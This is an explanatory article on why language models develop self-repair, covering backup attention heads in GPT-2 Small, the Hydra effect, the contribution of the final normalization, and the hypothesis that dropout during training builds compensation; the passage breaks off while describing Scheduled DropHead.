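# Why language models develop self-repair during training

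## What self-repair is and how it is measured

Self-repair occurs when an experimenter switches off one part of a trained language model and later parts change their output to partly compensate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their answers, encountered it as an obstacle when they disabled components that looked essential to a task and the model still performed almost as well. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the first case, in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. Larger models also self-repair, and it is still an open question why training produces this behaviour.

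A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so researchers usually shift the logits to average zero before measuring a change in one of them.

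A language model turns its input into logits through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 Small. Each layer has a set of attention heads (also twelve in GPT-2 Small) and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, while an MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of these components adds a vector to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers read from that sum. After the last layer, the model normalizes (rescales) the sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Because the components' outputs are simply added together, researchers can ask how much of an answer came from any one of them.

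### Mary, John and the spare heads

Wang and colleagues studied a task they named indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation here is "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

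They traced most of this performance to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a subset of components that together do the task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Near the end of the network, three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and index within the layer) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the residual stream at the last position, which raises its logit.

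The natural test of such an account is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and running the rest of the model as usual. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on one other text. Wang and colleagues used the mean over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. After this replacement, a name mover's output still indicates that a name should come next, but no longer indicates which name.

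When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. They classed eight of these as backup heads, using an arbitrary threshold on effect size. Backup heads contribute little to the task until the name movers are ablated. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Head 10.7, which is not one of the backups, also changed. It lowers the correct name's logit in the intact model but raised it slightly after the ablation.

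Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same hand-over on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the summed contribution of the eight backups to that margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the margin dropped by a further 0.57. This shows that the change in the backups keeps the margin from falling further, rather than merely accompanying the ablation.

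Gong and colleagues also tested whether the same heads would respond to any damage of similar severity. From 5,000 random trios of heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much harm their removal did. They ranked the remaining heads by how much each one's importance grew after a trio was removed, and checked whether the eight backups ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, this ranking scored 0.94 with the name movers removed and 0.40 with the matched trios removed, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

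### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Two quantities are needed to put a number on the behaviour. Write C₁, C₂, … for the vectors that the components add to the residual stream at the last position. If one holds the rescaling factor of the final normalization fixed, the logit of a given token is a linear function of their sum:

logit = w · (C₁ + C₂ + …) + b = w · C₁ + w · C₂ + … + b

Here w is the direction in the residual stream that raises this token's logit, and b is a constant. The term w · Cᵢ is the direct effect of component i, which is the amount its output adds to the logit with every other component held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit after ablating the component and letting everything after it respond.

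One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two. Ablating a component removes its own contribution and also deprives later components of whatever they were reading from it, so the damage ought to spread. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the reverse for most prompts and layers of the model they studied. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the discrepancy into a definition:

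self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the direct effect of the ablated head. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which on average does not raise the correct token's logit, so the direct effect falls to about zero and ΔDE is about −0.5. If no later component reacted, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network has compensated for three fifths of the loss.

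A negative result from the formula indicates self-repair only if the head opposes the correct token. If the head supports the correct token, a negative result means that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage and set aside. The formula also misses work that a component does only through others. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" matter a great deal to the task, but they act by redirecting other heads, so their direct effect is a poor baseline for judging whether anything replaces them. Rushing and Nanda call this restriction to direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

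### How much comes back

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout (the practice of zeroing random activations during training). They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole attention layers one at a time. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output from another prompt, and they averaged the results over 15 such replacements. They tracked the token that the intact model ranked highest.

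In one example, ablating attention layer 18 left most later attention layers nearly unchanged, but layer 20 contributed much more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which partly cancelled the attention layer's output in the intact model, cancelled less of it after the ablation. Both responses raise the logit, so both count as self-repair, although only the first resembles one component replacing another.

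The effect is strongest at middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in downstream changes. This means that the response closely tracked the size of the ablated layer's direct effect from prompt to prompt, not that 92% of the loss was restored. Past layer 13, the line relating the response to the direct effect always had a slope below one, so the repair fell short of the loss. Attention layers accounted for more of the response after early ablations, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that cancelled less. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the last layers had few later components that could respond.

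Factual prompts are a narrow and uniform kind of text. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary text, mostly using a million tokens at a time from The Pile, a large collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They found repair in later layers across the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and at several sizes. A head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, and there is little to repair on the rest, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that effect was greatest.

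In Pythia-410M, heads that looked well repaired on average were repaired heavily on some tokens and hardly at all on others. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For one head with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect was almost useless for predicting how ablation would change the logit. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing whole layers was too drastic and that removing single heads would give clearer results, but it did not. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

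Part of what they measured involves no response from any head or MLP layer. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor S′, and everything that remains grows. For a head with no attention or MLP layer after it,

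Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term gives +0.20 and the second −0.51. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They offer the figure as a rough indication, and they had to limit the values for individual tokens to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

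Normalization alone does not explain why the backup heads become more important. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factors at their values from the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the growth in other heads' importance shrank by more.

### What the ablation itself contributes

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) raises a more recent objection to ablation, which is that it compares only two states, with the component present and with it removed. Two different mechanisms could produce the same result. In reactive compensation, a later component switches on only when something upstream is missing. In standing compensation, the later component already counteracts the upstream signal in the intact model, in proportion to that signal, and ablation merely stops this counteraction.

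To tell these apart they varied the signal by degrees. Four instruction-tuned models had to judge statements true or false, and each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a chosen dose λ, where +1 is the neuron's own value on the statement, −1 its value on the twin, and 0 the midpoint with no information either way. They then measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. A component that switched on in an emergency would stay flat and then rise past some threshold. What they found was close to a straight line:

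contribution = own + γ · λ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, meaning that the component supported the verdict more as the upstream signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses left out of the fit. In GPT-2 Small, on the Mary and John task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

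The dose scale also shows that ordinary ablation is poorly controlled. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin, so the uninformative value is the midpoint, 2. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which is on the "false" side of the midpoint and twice as far from it as the neuron's value on the false statement. The experimenter meant to remove a signal, but the ablation adds a strong signal for the wrong answer. The dose differs for every pair of statements, which may explain some of the scatter in earlier measurements.

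The evidence for standing compensation is strong but narrow. It covers one true/false task read at a single token, later components chosen because their weights point to words for truth or falsity, and a few heads in one older model. The response levels off beyond λ = −1, so it is no longer linear there. A component with a negative slope can still support the answer overall. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small together gave "Mary" some direct support even before any intervention on the name movers. Gong and colleagues found that the response they measured grew step by step as more name movers were removed, which fits a graded coupling better than a mechanism that switches on only after damage.

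A trained language model contains mechanisms that limit the damage from removing a component, even though no components are removed when people use the model. McGrath and colleagues found this surprising because a model has limited parameters, which training should use to predict text. Robustness to a kind of ablation that never occurs at inference time looks to them like "a waste of parameters", and they ask what benefit it could provide.

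## Designed robustness or side effect: what an explanation must show

The worry about wasted parameters assumes that self-repair has some benefit, and it may have none. An explanation of its origin must distinguish what self-repair does in the finished model, what training rewarded, and the steps by which the weights came to produce it. McGrath and colleagues borrow this kind of distinction from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 set out four questions biologists can ask about a trait. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, gives their current names: mechanism, ontogeny (how the trait develops in an individual), phylogeny (how it evolved) and adaptive significance.

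Tinbergen's four questions about a trait concern its mechanism, its development in the individual, its evolutionary history and its adaptive significance. Research on self-repair has mostly addressed mechanism. For a language model, development and evolutionary history largely coincide, because a single training run both builds the network and exerts the pressure that shapes it. The question of adaptive significance becomes whether self-repair helps reduce the loss, the number that training minimizes, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. McGrath and colleagues use the four questions to point out that a trait with no benefit at inference, when people use the finished model, could still have had one during training.

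A trait can also become common without providing any benefit. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both pumping and thumping spread, so there is selection of both. But there is selection for a trait only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully, which is true only of pumping. Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* gives a simpler example, in which a sieve with round holes sorts marbles. All the round marbles are red and none of the square ones are, so only red marbles come through, even though the sieve sorts for shape.

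Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes one set of weights in small steps, each in a direction that should lower the loss. It does not choose among a population, but the distinction between a selected trait and a side effect still applies. Training selected for self-repair if the compensation itself lowered the training loss and the weights changed for that reason. If the weights changed because doing so lowered the loss in some other way, self-repair is a side effect.

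Self-repair in a finished model could be either designed robustness or a side effect. Sober would separate such cases by stopping hearts from pumping while leaving their noise, then muffling the noise while leaving the pumping, and comparing how the animals fare. Researchers can also remove a suspected cause of self-repair and retrain the language model, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the heart.

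### Two mechanisms with the same measured repair

McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model with an input u, a component whose output x equals u, and a later component f that can read both:

y = x + f(x, u)

They look for functions f that leave the output y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to 0, and they give two:

- Erasure: f = −x
- Backup: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Suppose u is 3. Under erasure, the later component contributes −3 in the intact model and 0 after the ablation, so y is 0 both times. Under backup, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 3 after the ablation, so y is 3 both times. In each case the ablation removes a direct effect of 3 and the output does not change, so self-repair is 0 − (−3) = 3. McGrath and colleagues reserve the term "self-repair" for the backup, but the formula gives both mechanisms the same score. The mechanisms differ in the intact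 model, where only erasure changes the output.

Complete erasure would be pointless because x would never affect the output. Rushing and Nanda give a more realistic version in which the later component cancels 70% of the earlier one, so f = −0.7x. Removing x then lowers the output by only 0.3x, from 0.3x to zero, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of repair in a real model, GPT-2 XL, on the Mary and John task. When they zeroed the ten name-retrieving heads with the largest direct contributions, repair restored 0.97 logits of the gap between the two names. Copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit, accounted for 0.32 of this. They had less to suppress after the ablation, so they lowered the logit less, as in the erasure solution. All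 other heads and the MLP layers together supplied a net 0.51, which combines components that contributed more with components that opposed the right name less. The final normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so.

### Why training should not build a pure backup

Erasure affects the output on ordinary text, so training can shape it directly. The backup is harder to explain, because an argument with three premises appears to rule it out:

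1. Gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it would alter the loss in states that the network enters during training.
2. A purely reactive backup contributes nothing while the network is intact, so its weights alter the loss only when something is missing.
3. Nothing is ever missing during training.

It follows that the weights behind such a backup receive no gradient, meaning that the loss has no slope along which to adjust them. A smooth version of the toy model makes this concrete. Let

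f(x, u) = −a · x + b · (u − x)

where the weight a sets the strength of the erasure and the weight b the strength of the backup. The backup term is zero when x = u and becomes b · u when x = 0. Raising a slightly changes the output y at a rate of −x, while raising b changes it at a rate of u − x. In the intact network x equals u, so changing b has no effect on the output and therefore none on the loss, whichever loss one chooses. Once x is 0, changing b alters the output at a rate of u, and gradient descent can adjust it.

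A weight that receives no gradient could keep its random starting value, although many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero and would slowly remove an unused backup. We would also not expect a backup left over by chance to match any particular component, but Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small are specific to the name movers.

If models do contain learned backups, at least one of the premises must be false. The most obvious candidate is the claim that nothing is missing during training. Training with dropout constantly damages the network on purpose. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that damage also happens by accident, when gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component, which they call "natural dropout". In either case, compensating for the damage would lower the training loss, so training would have selected for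 robustness.

The premise that a backup contributes nothing in the intact model may also be false. If x in the toy model is only an estimate of u and is wrong on some texts, then u − x is not always zero. With no erasure (a = 0), setting b to 1 makes the output exactly u, so training on ordinary text would favor raising b. The later component learns to correct everyday errors, and an ablation causes an unusually large one. Training would then have selected for accurate predictions, and robustness to ablation would be a side effect.

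A backup head may look idle only because the experimenter tested it on a narrow task. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by their importance in the intact model on the Mary and John task, and the ranking scored 0.60 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance. Yet Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads copying names on more general text with nothing ablated. These heads receive gradients from the texts where they copy names, however much or little they contribute to sentences about Mary and John.

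Finally, the argument applies only to learned behaviour. Some self-repair could come from the architecture, with the final normalization as the clearest example, without any weight encoding a response to damage.

### Repair that training did not have to learn

Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller factor, S′ instead of S, and enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda's formula for this effect also applies to the gap between two tokens' logits, which grows by a fraction (S/S′ − 1) of its original size. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the gap was 10 logits, the gap grows by 0.2 logits. They say that a head's direct effect is often significant in many models once it exceeds 1 logit, so a 2% change in the factor can offset a noticeable part of the effect lost by ablating a head.

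The factor usually shrinks because of how the outputs of different components line up. Let h be the head's output and q the sum of everything else in the stream. The squared length of the full stream is

|q + h|² = |q|² + 2 q · h + |h|²

Zero ablation removes the last two terms. Their sum is positive whenever the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest or is unrelated to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that alignment is especially likely when a head strongly supports the correct token, since other components probably support it too. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another vector, which adds some length back but is unlikely to line up with q.

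Their measurements on one head of Pythia-160M fit this account. Among the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, S exceeded S′ on 91% after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. They also ablated a head in the model's last layer, where only the normalization could respond because the attention heads and MLP in each Pythia layer work in parallel. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it.

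Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally. They came to see the part of self-repair that comes from normalization as a side effect of unrelated mathematical properties of the model, combined with the way ablation changes the length of the residual stream vector. Normalization divides this vector by its scale on every text, whether or not anything has been ablated, and engineers introduced it to stabilize training.

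An experiment in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) comes close to Sober's test. The researchers replaced the division in each normalization step of all four sizes of GPT-2 with division by a constant, one step at a time, while continuing to train each model on a small amount of text. The smallest model ended with a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalization. The corresponding losses for GPT-2 XL were 2.51 and 2.48.

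Baroni and colleagues then compared two estimates of what each head in the smallest model contributes to the correct token's logit. One holds the scaling factor fixed, and the other subtracts the head's output from the final stream and lets the factor adjust. The estimates differed by 49% of the average contribution in the original model and did not differ in the model without normalization. The 49% does not measure repair alone, because it also counts tokens on which the rescaling made the loss worse. Still, the model can lose this source of repair and predict text almost as well, which suggests that protection from missing heads is not what makes normalization useful. Further training did not close the small gap in loss, so normalization seems to make some contribution in the finished model.

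It is less certain how much self-repair comes from normalization. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate 30%, but this figure depends on their decision to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%. The upper limit lowers the average because normalization contributed more than the head's entire direct effect on many tokens. The lower limit raises it by treating tokens where normalization worsened the damage as zero. They note that the result could partly reflect normalization outweighing the head's direct effect in 30% of cases, which is different from restoring 30% of that effect on a typical token.

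Gupta and colleagues' measurements in GPT-2 XL suggest that normalization plays a smaller role on the Mary and John task. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, however many heads they removed. Beyond about 140 heads, it became slightly negative, adding to the harm.

Ahmad and colleagues found a much lower figure in their true/false experiments, where normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. They examined one later neuron in each of three models and calculated how far its contribution would have moved if only the scaling factor had changed. In half of the twelve cases, the calculated change was in the wrong direction. Rescaling also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. Yet the Qwen neuron's contribution went from −2.86 to +4.08 on true statements at the strongest dose.

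The 30% and 4.5% figures have different denominators. Rushing and Nanda divided by the direct effect of the head they had removed, while Ahmad and colleagues divided by the change in a later neuron's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues also used a different intervention, pushing a signal toward its opposite, and well past it at high doses, rather than deleting the signal. If this adds a vector v to a stream s, the stream's squared length changes by 2 s · v + |v|². The first term is negative because the new signal opposes the existing one, but the second grows with the square of the dose, so a large enough dose makes the stream longer.

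The stream did grow longer on true statements in the Gemma and Qwen models. The 4.5% figure comes from one such case, where the longer stream weakened a neuron's effect against the right answer. In an ordinary ablation, deleting a component shortens the stream, which strengthens what remains. Ahmad and colleagues therefore say their result does not transfer to deletions, where they accept that normalization has a real effect.

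### What each hypothesis predicts

Learned mechanisms must explain the large part of self-repair that normalization does not. The table lists what we would expect to see if each proposed origin were the main cause. Training would have selected for protection from damage only if the main cause were one of the origins in the first two rows.

Comparing models trained with and without dropout can test the dropout hypothesis but cannot distinguish between the others, because they all allow compensation without dropout. Depth is a weaker test than it looks, because later components can respond to an ablation only if the model has components after the ablated one. The behaviour of the intact model separates the hypotheses better. For example, redundant copies and independent paths can keep a model accurate after an ablation without self-repair in the sense of the formula, since their contributions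 need not change.

| Hypothesis | If training uses no dropout | Timing in training | Depth | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout trains backups | Little or no repair | While dropout is on, once there are useful components to back up | Wherever dropout acts and later layers remain | Backups can be idle |
| Training accidentally breaks components | Repair remains | Mostly while updates are large enough to break something | After the components that break most often | Backups can be idle |
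| Gradient descent favours redundancy | Copies remain | As the duplicated components form | No fixed depth; copies may share a layer | Copies already contribute |
| Residual networks act as ensembles of short paths | Robustness remains | Once several layers contribute to the answer | Spread across the layers | Paths work largely independently |
| Iterative inference | Repair remains | As later layers learn to correct earlier ones | Strongest when many layers follow the ablation | Later layers correct ordinary errors |
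| Calibration pressure | Repair remains | Once the model would otherwise be overconfident | Mainly late layers | Late components lower the leading token's logit |
| Offsetting of imprecise contributions | Repair remains | With or after the components being offset | After those components | Later components cancel part of what earlier ones write |
| Final normalization | Repair remains | Once head outputs line up with the rest of the stream | Any layer, including the last | No component has to respond |

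## How dropout could train a model to repair itself

In the paper that described the backup heads, Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the heads came from the use of dropout during training, so that GPT-2 Small was "optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They did not test the idea and called for more work on it. If they are right, self-repair is a response to damage that actually occurred during training.

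### Dropout and co-adaptation

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples well but does worse on new ones. Each time the network sees a training example, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Leave out each hidden unit with probability p, independently of the others. Hinton and colleagues used 0.5.
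2. Run the example through the units that remain and compute the loss.
3. Compute gradients through those units only, and use them to update the weights.
4. Put every unit back and draw a new random selection for the next example.

After training, all the units are present, so at p = 0.5 there are about twice as many as at each training step. Hinton and colleagues therefore halved the outgoing weights. Most current software makes the correction during training instead, by dividing the surviving activations by 1 − p. At p = 0.1, an activation of 2 becomes 0 a tenth of the time and 2.22 otherwise, so its average is still 2.

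On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for an ordinary network of this kind was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

Hinton and colleagues attribute such gains to a reduction in co-adaptation, where a unit is helpful only in combination with several specific other units. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) explain that ordinary training leads to co-adaptation because the gradient for each weight depends on what all the other units are doing, so a unit can change in ways that fix the mistakes of others. The resulting combinations may fit the training data closely but fail on new data. With dropout, any of the other units may be absent, so a unit has to be useful alongside whichever ones are present. Srivastava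 and colleagues compare this to a theory of sexual reproduction in which shuffling genes breaks up sets that work well only together and favours genes that work with many others.

To look for the effect, researchers trained two small networks to reconstruct images of digits, one with dropout and one without. Both did so about equally well. Individual units in the network trained without dropout did not seem to detect anything meaningful, while those in the network trained with dropout detected edges, strokes and spots.

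This account seems to conflict with the hypothesis about backup heads. In self-repair, one component makes up for the loss of another, but the inventors of dropout wanted to stop units from relying on others to correct their mistakes. Whether dropout encourages compensation depends on the kind of compensation.

### Sharing the work between copies

Consider a single linear unit that predicts a number y from inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢ. Dropout multiplies each input by a random factor, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). The expected squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so

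expected loss = (y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Srivastava and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for linear regression, in which dropout adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty squares each input's contribution, so it is highest when most of the prediction comes from one input.

Suppose the unit receives two copies of the same signal, both equal to 1, and must output 1, so their weights must sum to 1. Without dropout, any split of the weight gives zero loss. With p = 0.1, the factor p/(1 − p) is 0.111. If one copy has all the weight, the penalty is 0.111 × 1² = 0.111. If each copy has half, it is 0.111 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.056. Gradient descent will therefore even out the weights. More copies would lower the penalty further, but Srivastava and colleagues consider copying a poor defence, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy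 channel. They expect units in the same layer to keep learning different things.

Language models output probabilities, for which the penalty takes a different form. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked it out for logistic regression, which predicts one of two outcomes. If q is the probability the model gives to one of them, the penalty on an example is approximately

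½ · p/(1 − p) · q(1 − q) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 at even odds and shrinks as the model becomes more confident. On the task where researchers found the backup heads, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.56. If those are the only two options, q is 0.97 and q(1 − q) is about 0.027, so the pressure to share is roughly nine times weaker than at even odds. The true reduction is probably smaller, because Wager and colleagues found that their approximation tends to underestimate the penalty on very confident predictions.

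They also point out that dropout does not penalize a weight on examples where its input is zero. A rarely active feature can therefore keep a large weight if it leads to a confident prediction when active. In a simulation, they mixed 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, with 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On test examples where a useful feature was active, logistic regression was right 73% of the time with dropout and 66% with a standard penalty on squared weights. A head that is active only when there is a name to copy, and then copies it confidently, resembles one of these useful features. Dropout may do little to spread such a head's work across other heads, but this analysis is of a one-layer model and can only suggest what happens in a model with twelve layers.

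Even where dropout does lead to sharing, the result is not self-repair. Ablating one of the two copies that each contribute 0.5 to a logit removes a direct effect of 0.5 and lowers the logit by 0.5, so self-repair is −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0. The model is more robust, since ablating a single component that made the whole contribution would have lowered the logit by 1. But the surviving copy contributes exactly what it did before. A test that only measures how much performance drops when a component is removed cannot distinguish this robustness from a response by later components.

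### Learning to respond to a missing part

The toy model of a backup shows what else dropout can do. Its later component adds b · (u − x) to the earlier component's output x, and the weight b receives no gradient while x equals the input u. If dropout multiplies x by its random factor, while u remains available by another route, and the right output is u, then

expected loss = (1 − b)² · p/(1 − p) · u²

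At b = 0 and p = 0.1, the slope of this loss with respect to b is −0.222u², so gradient descent increases b and starts to build the backup.

The later component is also subject to dropout, which slightly limits how much the network should depend on it, so the loss is lowest at b = 1 − p, or 0.9. For u = 1, the expected loss is then 0.011, compared with 0.056 for two copies that share equally and 0.111 for a component with no help. After training, with dropout off, x equals u and the backup contributes nothing. If an experimenter sets x to zero, the backup contributes 0.9 and the output falls from 1 to 0.9. Self-repair is −0.1 − (−1) = 0.9. This component would look like the backup heads because it is idle in the intact model and becomes active after the ablation.

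The later component can respond only if it reads both the damaged signal, x, and another source of the same information, u. With x alone, it could not distinguish a zero caused by dropout from a zero in u. With u alone, it could share the work but could not detect when to contribute more. Attention heads in the same layer are in this second position because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Dropout can train them to share the work, but only components in later layers can learn to respond to the damage.

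A backup of this kind can respond gradually. Plotted against x, its output, b · u − b · x, is a straight line with a negative slope, as in the dose experiments of Ahmad and colleagues. Their results count against a backup that switches on only at a threshold, but not against a graded one trained by dropout.

Dropout has the opposite effect on erasure. If a later component cancels 70% of an earlier contribution of 1, the intact output is 0.3. When dropout removes only the canceller, the output rises to 1. At p = 0.1, dropout adds a variance of about 0.07 to the output, even if the canceller writes nothing when the earlier contribution is dropped. A single component that wrote 0.3 directly would add only 0.01. An eraser is co-adapted in Hinton's sense because it is useful only alongside the component it opposes, so dropout should discourage it. Yet copy-suppression heads, which work by erasure,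 supplied about a third of the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL. If OpenAI used dropout for that model too, some other advantage must have outweighed the penalty.

### What dropout removes in GPT-2

The toy model loses a whole component at once, but GPT-2 Small may never have done so. GPT-2 largely follows the design of OpenAI's first GPT model, for which OpenAI reported a dropout rate of 0.1 on the vectors that represent the input tokens, the attention weights, and the output of each attention and MLP layer. The widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2 has the same default rates, so OpenAI probably used them for GPT-2 too.

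Dropout on an attention layer's output is far from equivalent to removing a head. In GPT-2 Small, the output is a vector of 768 numbers. Dropout zeroes about 77 of them and enlarges the rest by 11%. The model has already summed the outputs of the twelve heads, so dropout affects the same 77 positions for all of them. If a head's direct effect were spread evenly over the 768 numbers, dropout would make it vary by only about 1%. The variation is larger when some of the numbers raise the logit and others lower it, but it is still noise in the combined output of all twelve heads.

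Dropout on the attention weights is much more like an ablation. These weights determine how much a head reads from each earlier position, and Wang and colleagues found that the name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention, out of a total of 1, on "Mary". At a rate of 0.1, dropout sets that weight to zero one time in ten. The head then writes hardly anything about "Mary", but the rest of the network is working and a later head can still read the name in the text, so both requirements for learning a response are met.

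With three name movers and independent draws, at least one would lose its attention to "Mary" 27% of the time, but all three would lose it only 0.1% of the time. The model would therefore get frequent practice at replacing one name mover and very little at replacing all three, which is the ablation that caused only a 5% drop in GPT-2 Small. A backup that contributes more for each missing name mover could bridge this gap, because it would also respond when all three are missing. This makes the dropout hypothesis mechanically plausible for GPT-2 Small. The argument depends on attention dropout, so it would not apply to a model with dropout only on layer outputs.

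### Training with whole layers or heads removed

Several research groups have gone further than standard dropout and trained networks with entire layers or heads missing. If training with missing parts makes a network robust to losing them, these methods should show the effect most clearly.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, randomly skipped blocks of layers while training residual networks to recognize images. In a residual network, as in a language model, each block adds its output to a running sum, so skipping a block leaves the sum unchanged. They skipped a different random set of blocks for each small batch of training images. The chance of keeping a block fell from nearly 1 at the input to 0.5 at the end, so a network of 54 blocks trained with about 40 on average. Its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 5.25%, compared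 with 6.41% for the same network trained with every block present. On the much larger ImageNet collection there was no gain (21.98% against 21.78%). Huang and colleagues wanted faster training and better accuracy, and they used all the blocks at test time. Their results therefore show that a network can learn well when blocks are skipped during training, but not that it tolerates the loss of a block afterwards.

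Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, wanted to remove layers after training to get smaller models without retraining. Their method, LayerDrop, skipped each layer with probability 0.2 during training. In a 16-layer language model, it lowered the full model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better) on test text from 18.7 to 18.3. When they then deleted every other layer, the remaining eight reached a perplexity of 20.78 on a separate validation set with no further training.

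Additional training of the eight layers improved this only to 20.56, so they already worked well together. Training had rarely used so few layers, since a drop rate of 0.2 leaves eight or fewer of the 16 in place less than 1% of the time. The shortened models also did better than models of the same depth trained from scratch. Deleting layers from a model trained without LayerDrop gave poor results, which Fan and colleagues attributed to the model not having been trained with missing layers. Even with LayerDrop, removing consecutive layers was harmful, especially when they made up the first or last half of the network.

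*Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) is the closest experiment to the question of backup heads because it removed attention heads. Zhou and colleagues trained models to translate English into German, dropping each head with probability 0.2 and scaling up the rest. In a second version, the rate started high, fell to zero early in training and then rose again. They chose the high starting rate because earlier work had found that a few heads come to dominate at the very beginning of training.

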